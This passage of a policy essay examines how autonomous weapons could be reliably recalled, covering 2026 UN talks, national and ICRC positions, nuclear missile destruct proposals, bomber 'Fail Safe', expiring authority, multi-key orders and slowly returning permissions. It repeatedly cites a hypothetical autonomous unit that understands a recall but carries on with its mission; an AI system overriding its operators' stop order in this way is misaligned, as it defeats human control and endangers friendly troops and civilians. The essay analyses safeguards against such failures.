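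According to the ICRC's delegate, the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, a weapon that nobody can recall may be lawful if strict limits on its targets, time and area keep its effects under control. The remarks appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September debate.

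### The decision of 21 November 2026

At the convention's review conference in Geneva, governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. They have until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not commit to making it binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

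The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. A clause on stopping weapons must therefore be acceptable to the countries that build them. Until the parties reach an agreement, the decision itself does not require anyone to give a weapon a stop function.

The texts compare as follows on the points that matter most for a misread recall.

| Text | Must a stop function exist? | Must it be protected against forgery? | Must testers measure how often it refuses genuine orders? |
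|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Partly: operators need deactivation procedures, but not every weapon must accept a recall in flight | Yes, through general rules on tampering, cybersecurity and interference | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No: deactivation is an example of a safeguard | Not specifically | No |
| ICRC position (2021 and 2026) | Yes, as a recommendation | Not specifically | No |
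| GGE on LAWS, draft of December 2025 | It should, but a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism is enough | No | No |

### Whether existing reviews and tests are enough

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate argued in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Türkiye does not want the UN text to become the basis for a treaty.

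The best argument for relying on existing reviews is that testing a weapon's overall results can catch failures that no rule-writer thought to list. The Pentagon's definition of failure already includes human error, degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. If a weapon has to perform well despite all of these, a separate rule about recalls may seem unnecessary. A badly written rule could also lead designers to choose a channel on which recall orders are easy to forge.

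But recalls are so rare that refusing them would barely affect a weapon's overall record in a general test. Even if testers found the fault, it might not be repaired, as the Army's experience with Patriot showed. Requiring testers to measure how often a weapon refuses recalls would fit within the testing system these states prefer, since it would only specify what to count. The case for leaving out this requirement is therefore weak, although a government could reasonably keep the results secret.

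In the September debate, Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Hawley's research on Patriot supports part of this objection, since he found people very bad at stepping in correctly at such short notice.

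Singapore's objection is a strong argument against requiring someone to supervise every shot, but a much weaker one against requiring a stop function, because a weapon can have a stop function without anyone controlling it constantly. The ICRC's delegate made a similar point about measures that contain the word "can", which require users to be able to do something, not to do it every time. Several of the documented friendly-fire cases also occurred in air defence, and a prompt order might have prevented Gettysburg's second launch.

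A stop requirement could also give false assurance. A weapon might obey every recall on a test range, then fly beyond radio contact in war. Commanders who believed they could call it back might launch it on weaker information than they would otherwise accept. In a related comment on the UN text, Bangladesh warned that human involvement should not become "merely remote or procedural". The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, which shows that some armed forces will use weapons with no radio link at all.

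The usual reply is to add a rule for what the weapon does when no order can reach it. The Pentagon's "terminate or obtain" rule works this way once a weapon can no longer keep to its limits, and the UN draft's self-deactivation option could too. But if a weapon stops by default, an enemy can halt an attack by jamming, and stopping would be dangerous in a system defending a ship. Stopping by default also would not help with a weapon that receives the recall and rejects it, or with one like Colijn and Podar's hypothetical unit, which interprets the order correctly but carries on.

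For those weapons, the protection against false assurance is to measure how often they reject genuine orders to stop and to tell the commander the result. Suppose tests under jamming showed that a weapon rejected one genuine recall order in ten. A commander who knew this could still launch it at a radar site far from friendly troops, but would have good reason to choose another weapon if those troops might reach the site before it did.

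## Proposals for a recall channel that resists tampering

Measuring how often a weapon rejects genuine recalls warns the commander but does not reduce the rejections. Designers who try to reduce them must also contend with an enemy who wants to stop the weapon. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that if a weapon has an off button, "the adversary is going to try very hard to push the button themselves".

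Danks proposes that a person make a go/no-go decision just before the weapon starts its mission, and accepts that nobody may be able to recall it afterwards. The enemy then can't trigger a recall. But the decision can rely only on information available at launch. In the invented case of the captured radar site, the commander would have approved the launch, because the news arrived after the drone had left. Danks acknowledges that this problem is more serious for weapons that can loiter for a long time.

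Other published proposals keep some way of stopping a weapon after launch. If the channel also accepts new targets, an enemy who breaks into it might turn a drone on its owner. Restricting the channel to stop orders limits the harm for most attack weapons, since the enemy can at worst waste the drone, but not for a gun protecting a ship.

### A separate receiver for stop orders

Missile test ranges have long used a similar abort system. The United States and Russia generally fit test missiles with explosives so that a radioed order can break up a missile that goes off course (Karas, *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, 2001). The equipment normally works independently of the missile's guidance computer, because a fault in that computer may be the reason for destroying the missile.

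An autonomous weapon could carry something similar, a small receiver that checks stop orders and cuts off the weapon's ability to attack if one passes. The order would not go through an anomaly detector or language model. The receiver would have no record of which nearby objects the threat classifier had labelled hostile, so a recall relayed by a mislabelled aircraft would still work, unless the weapon had already shot the aircraft down. The receiver would also stop Colijn and Podar's unit, which puts its mission above a recall, as long as the mission software could not switch the receiver off.

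A simple receiver is also easier to protect. Vignard notes that a system that performs more functions has more points of weakness, although no weapon is likely to be completely invulnerable.

A range officer used this equipment to destroy the space shuttle's boosters shortly after the Challenger explosion, according to *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990). An officer also came within seconds of destroying the missile in the third test of the submarine-launched Trident II.

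But no enemy tries to impersonate the officer on a test range, and a receiver that checks only the code will accept orders from anyone who has the right one. By the earlier Bayes calculation, letting the mission software also reject suspicious orders would add little security unless the enemy has stolen a key, so the security of a separate receiver depends mostly on how well its owners guard the keys.

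The operator may also not want to destroy the weapon, especially if it is expensive or flying over a town. Frankel suggested that a cruise missile could instead turn towards an uninhabited area. But the missile's steering computer would have to carry out that order, so the stop function would no longer be independent of that computer. A designer could get most of the benefits of both approaches by having the recall go to the mission computer first, and having the separate receiver disarm the weapon if it did not turn back within a set time.

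### Destroying nuclear missiles after launch

The fullest debate about using such a receiver in war concerns nuclear missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) points out that these missiles cannot be called back as bombers can, and have no self-destruct mechanism. Yet in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the missile's owner would "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, found it remarkable that the United States had since built nothing that could do this in flight. He searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea.

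The military had a reason to resist recall mechanisms. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, quote General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Power warned that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapons. They also quote the writer Eric Schlosser, who found that the command feared the Soviets might "detonate them all in midflight". An enemy who obtained the codes could disable the deterrent within minutes, then attack with much less fear of retaliation.

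Frankel had argued for the idea in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988), and his 1990 paper set out how a system might work. Sensors would detect every launch and alert a control centre. Officials there would find out whether anyone with launch authority had ordered it. If nobody had, they would send a destruct order by satellite and tell the threatened country where the missile was.

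Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method. But the other country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate, so Frankel wanted an explosion that it could detect. Because the missile's owner could fake a conventional explosion, Frankel also considered a very small nuclear one high above the earth.

Much of the paper deals with the fear of stolen codes. Frankel would store them at several centres, each responsible for only part of the arsenal. If ten centres shared the codes for 400 missiles equally, a thief who stole everything from one could destroy only 40. He also proposed splitting individual codes so that no centre could send a destruct order alone. To prevent guessing, the receiver would accept only a limited number of attempts.

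These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". To address this, Frankel proposed a second order, "disable", that would irreversibly turn off the destruct mechanism. The country's leaders could send it once they had made a final decision to wage nuclear war, and a stolen destruct code would then be useless. In peacetime or a crisis, when an accidental launch is the greater worry, the mechanism would stay on.

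The disable order is a good answer to Power's objection, but after sending it, the leaders cannot stop the missiles either, even if they learn that they made a mistake. Frankel therefore excluded from the order missiles launched on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, because a false alarm is most likely then. Leaders could still recall those missiles, but a thief with the codes could also destroy them.

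Karas raised a different problem, which better codes would not solve. The other side might detect the launch and fire its own missiles at once. By the time it could confirm that the first missiles had been destroyed, it might be too late to destroy its own. Karas also thought the system would be costly and would give commanders only a few extra minutes. Frankel expected about 20 minutes for intercontinental missiles. There would be much less time for a missile from a nearby submarine. American submarines close to Russia could attack within about ten minutes, according to *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher, 2004).

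An off button could also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel accepted that it would make launching on warning a more credible threat, because a president could use the flight time to check whether the attack was real. He mentioned the worry that a president might "play chicken" with missiles, but thought 40 years of nuclear history made this unlikely. That history is weak evidence, since no leader in those years could have launched missiles and then destroyed them in flight.

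Retired submarine commanders disliked the mechanism because it would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. They objected even more to locks that could stop them from firing. Frankel explained that a commander who has fired has no further responsibility for the missile, so destroying it later interferes less with the commander's authority than a lock would.

The idea has resurfaced several times. Cole (2001) reported that Sam Nunn, a former US senator, had proposed self-destruct devices as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defence. The research organisation RAND listed them among ten options in a study of nuclear safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003). David Mosher, who co-wrote the study, found the option of placing sensors around missile silos, so that each country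 could see whether the other had launched, particularly compelling. His 2004 plan still included a destruct system within five to seven years.

Nobody appears to have deployed such a channel. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine Corps general and a technology executive, wrote in 2024 that it was still impossible to recall or deactivate a nuclear missile in flight. They want the United States to make this possible in Sentinel, its programme to replace its land-based missiles, by adding a secure one-way link for the president's abort order. Their case rests mainly on better encryption and chip protection. These defend well against an outsider who forges an order, but less well against an insider with access to the codes, which was the threat Power had in mind.

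The military's refusal to fit nuclear missiles with a remote abort is not a strong reason to omit one from drones. A stolen code could let an enemy disable a nuclear power's whole deterrent, while stopping one drone usually prevents only one attack. However, drone control equipment is often near the front, where an enemy can capture it more easily than at a guarded missile base. Giving every drone its own key would limit what each capture exposes.

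### Permission that expires

A separate receiver cannot help if the stop order never arrives. Expiring authority deals with this by making the weapon stop unless it receives a renewal. Scharre distinguishes machines that stop after each task and wait for approval from those that carry on unless someone halts them. Expiring authority falls between the two.

American nuclear bombers worked on a similar principle in the late 1950s. Crews on alert could take off on warning, but they had to turn back at a set point on the route unless they received an order to proceed. The Air Force called this "Fail Safe", and later "positive control". According to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, "positive control" in current American usage instead refers to making sure that nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered.

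Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the procedure for bomber crews in 1958. A crew that received the order to proceed had to check it with base, guard against a decoy and obtain a further confirmation. Unlike in the novel *Fail-Safe*, headquarters could still recall the aircraft at any moment before it dropped its bombs.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret document from 1958, reports that the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft tested. Suppose that 100 bombers took off because of a false alarm. If the crews needed a recall order to turn back and 95% received it, about five would fly on to their targets. Under positive control, all 100 would turn back without needing an order. In a real war, however, about five crews would miss the "go" order and fly home.

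The same memo warned against launching missiles on an uncertain alarm, because they "could not be turned back". The chief of staff had already ordered the alert bombers to take off automatically in a defence emergency. According to the National Security Archive, an exercise from September to December 1958 kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously, with frequent radio messages that required no answer. The bombers would have headed for the Soviet Union only on a separate go-code.

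This record is encouraging but limited. Time reported that no bomber sent up in an emergency because of unidentified radar contacts had ever reached its turning point, so crews had apparently not yet had to apply the rule in a real false alarm. The rule also did not reassure the Soviet Union, which complained to the UN Security Council in April 1958 about American flights with nuclear bombs towards its frontiers. Christian Herter, in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, noted that the "Fail Safe" concept had been public since November 1957, but the Soviets could not tell from the ground whether a crew would turn back. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1991.

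In the radar-site case, headquarters would call off the attack by no longer renewing the permission, without having to send the drone anything, and the drone would break off when the last renewal ran out. The drone would also break off if it rejected a genuine renewal, so that error would stop an attack rather than kill friendly troops. The drone would still have to authenticate renewals, because a forged one could keep an attack going after headquarters tried to end it.

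The weakness is jamming, which could end attacks that headquarters wants to continue. A longer permission makes this less likely but also delays the stop. As an illustration, suppose that an operator sends a renewal every minute during a 20-minute attack, that half of the renewals are lost, and that the losses are independent:

| How long each renewal lasts | Longest time the attack can continue after the last renewal | Chance that a wanted attack lapses |
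|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | nearly 100% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | about 25% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | about 0.6% |

Ten minutes would have been short enough to save the troops at the radar site, since the drone was 20 minutes away. It would have been too long if the news had come when the drone was five minutes away, so an explicit recall is still useful for a weapon with expiring authority. Real losses also come in long stretches, particularly under heavy jamming like that in Ukraine, so the true chance of a lapse could be much higher than the table shows.

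No single authorization period will suit every weapon, and the authorization for a system defending a ship could never safely lapse. The Russian drones without antennas could not receive renewals, so they could only have had one fixed time limit from launch.

### Orders that need several key-holders

If an order needs several people's approval, one stolen key is not enough to issue it. The best-known related nuclear safeguard is the permissive action link, an electronic lock on a warhead. War on the Rocks describes it as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. The United States introduced these locks in the 1960s for its nuclear weapons overseas, but Frankel wrote that by 1990 it had still not fitted them to the thousands on its naval vessels.

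The locks protect against unauthorized attacks. Applying the same caution to a stop order can be dangerous, because each extra approval is another step where a genuine order can be delayed or lost, as the USS Liberty case showed.

Frankel suggested a way round this for his split codes, in which any sufficient number of pieces would do, even if others were missing. Suppose that each key-holder has a 90% chance of being reachable with a working key, that an enemy has a 5% chance of stealing any particular key, and that all these events are independent:

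| Keys needed to stop the weapon | Chance that a genuine order works | Chance that an enemy can stop the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three | 73% | about 0.01% |

Requiring any two of three keys rejects fewer genuine orders than requiring a single key, and gives the enemy less chance of forging an order. It would also help the deputy who takes over after an attack destroys headquarters, provided that two key-holders survive elsewhere.

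The advantage shrinks if the key-holders are not independent. An attack on one building could kill two of them, and one spy might copy several keys. Two people also need time to agree, and in the Gettysburg case no officer promptly gave the order to stop.

An attack drone could therefore stop on any one key but need two to resume the attack. On the figures above, an enemy would have about a 14% chance of being able to stop it, which a commander may accept if another drone can attack later. A system that protects a ship would need stricter rules for stopping.

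The right people must also hold the keys. Frankel proposed that whenever leaders delegate the authority to launch a missile to a lower level of command, they should also delegate the authority to destroy it. Applied to drones, this means a unit allowed to launch one without asking headquarters should also be able to stop it without asking.

### Permissions that return slowly

The proposals so far depend on messages from people. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argued that when a weapon's own information becomes unreliable, its software should lose permissions at once and regain them only after a delay and further checks.

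Oktenli's example is a munition loitering in an area that a commander has approved. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link flickers back and a target track looks steady for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission at the first good reading, the munition could attack on evidence that has barely improved. An enemy could also create such a moment deliberately.

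Under the rule, designers first specify what evidence each action needs, such as reliable navigation for flying and a confirmed target identity for attacking. The weapon loses permission for an action as soon as any mandatory evidence is lost, and regains it only after sustained good evidence, independent confirmation, new operator input or some combination of these. The restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it, so the software must check again if the target track changes before the attack. Finally, testers try to make the weapon regain a permission too early, recording its permissions throughout the test.

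Engineers already use a similar idea, hysteresis, in ordinary machines. A thermostat that turns heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 will not keep switching around 20. Oktenli gives no example of a weapon that applies the rule to its permission to attack, so the rule's record in combat is unknown. Oktenli considers the rule compatible with the Pentagon's directive, but testers are not yet required to measure weapon permissions over time.

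Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy who knows about the rule will jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon with full authority would convert "uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. The weapon should lose only the affected permissions, and might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a chosen area. Oktenli adds that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, so a rule that forces the enemy to jam continuously makes the jammer easier to find.

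This is a good argument against attacking on poor evidence, but it does not remove the safe area. If the jamming lasts, the radar site survives, even if the drone does useful work nearby. Whether that is acceptable depends on the weapon, and Oktenli agrees that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition loitering near civilians.

The rule could be extended to stop orders, although Oktenli does not do this. A weapon that rejected a recall would treat the failed check as a reason to suspend its attack, and would need fresh, authenticated permission to resume. A genuine order sent with an outdated key would then at least cause a pause. But an enemy could cause the same pause without stealing a key, simply by sending a message that fails the check, so this extension suits only weapons whose attacks can be delayed with little harm.

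### Which failures each proposal addresses

Designers can combine these proposals. For instance, a separate receiver could enforce the expiry of permission, so that mission software with the wrong goal could not extend its own permission. But each added mechanism can also stop the weapon by mistake, which raises the overall rate of mistaken stops. Three independent mechanisms that each wrongly stop 2% of attacks would together wrongly stop about 5.9%.

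The table shows how much each proposal would help with the three routes to a misread order and the two failures that resemble them. The entries for slow return assume that it is extended to stop orders. Frankel's destruct system counts as a separate receiver, with several key-holders added.

| Failure | Separate receiver | Expiring authority | Several key-holders | Slow return of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
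| Failed authentication | No: it must still check the order | Yes: the attack ends when renewals stop | Partly: others can send the order if one key fails | Partly: the failed check causes a pause |
| Order judged a deception | Yes: no classifier judges the order | Yes | No | Partly: only if the judgement causes a pause |
| Sender classified as hostile | Partly: the order works, but the weapon may attack the relay first | Partly: permission lapses, but perhaps after an attack on the relay | No | Partly: only if doubtful evidence is not enough to attack the relay |
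| Order never received | No | Yes | Partly: another key-holder may have a working link | Partly: only if losing the link removes permission to attack |
| Order outweighed by the mission | Yes, if the mission software cannot override it | Yes, if the mission software cannot extend its own permission | No | Only if separate software controls the permissions |
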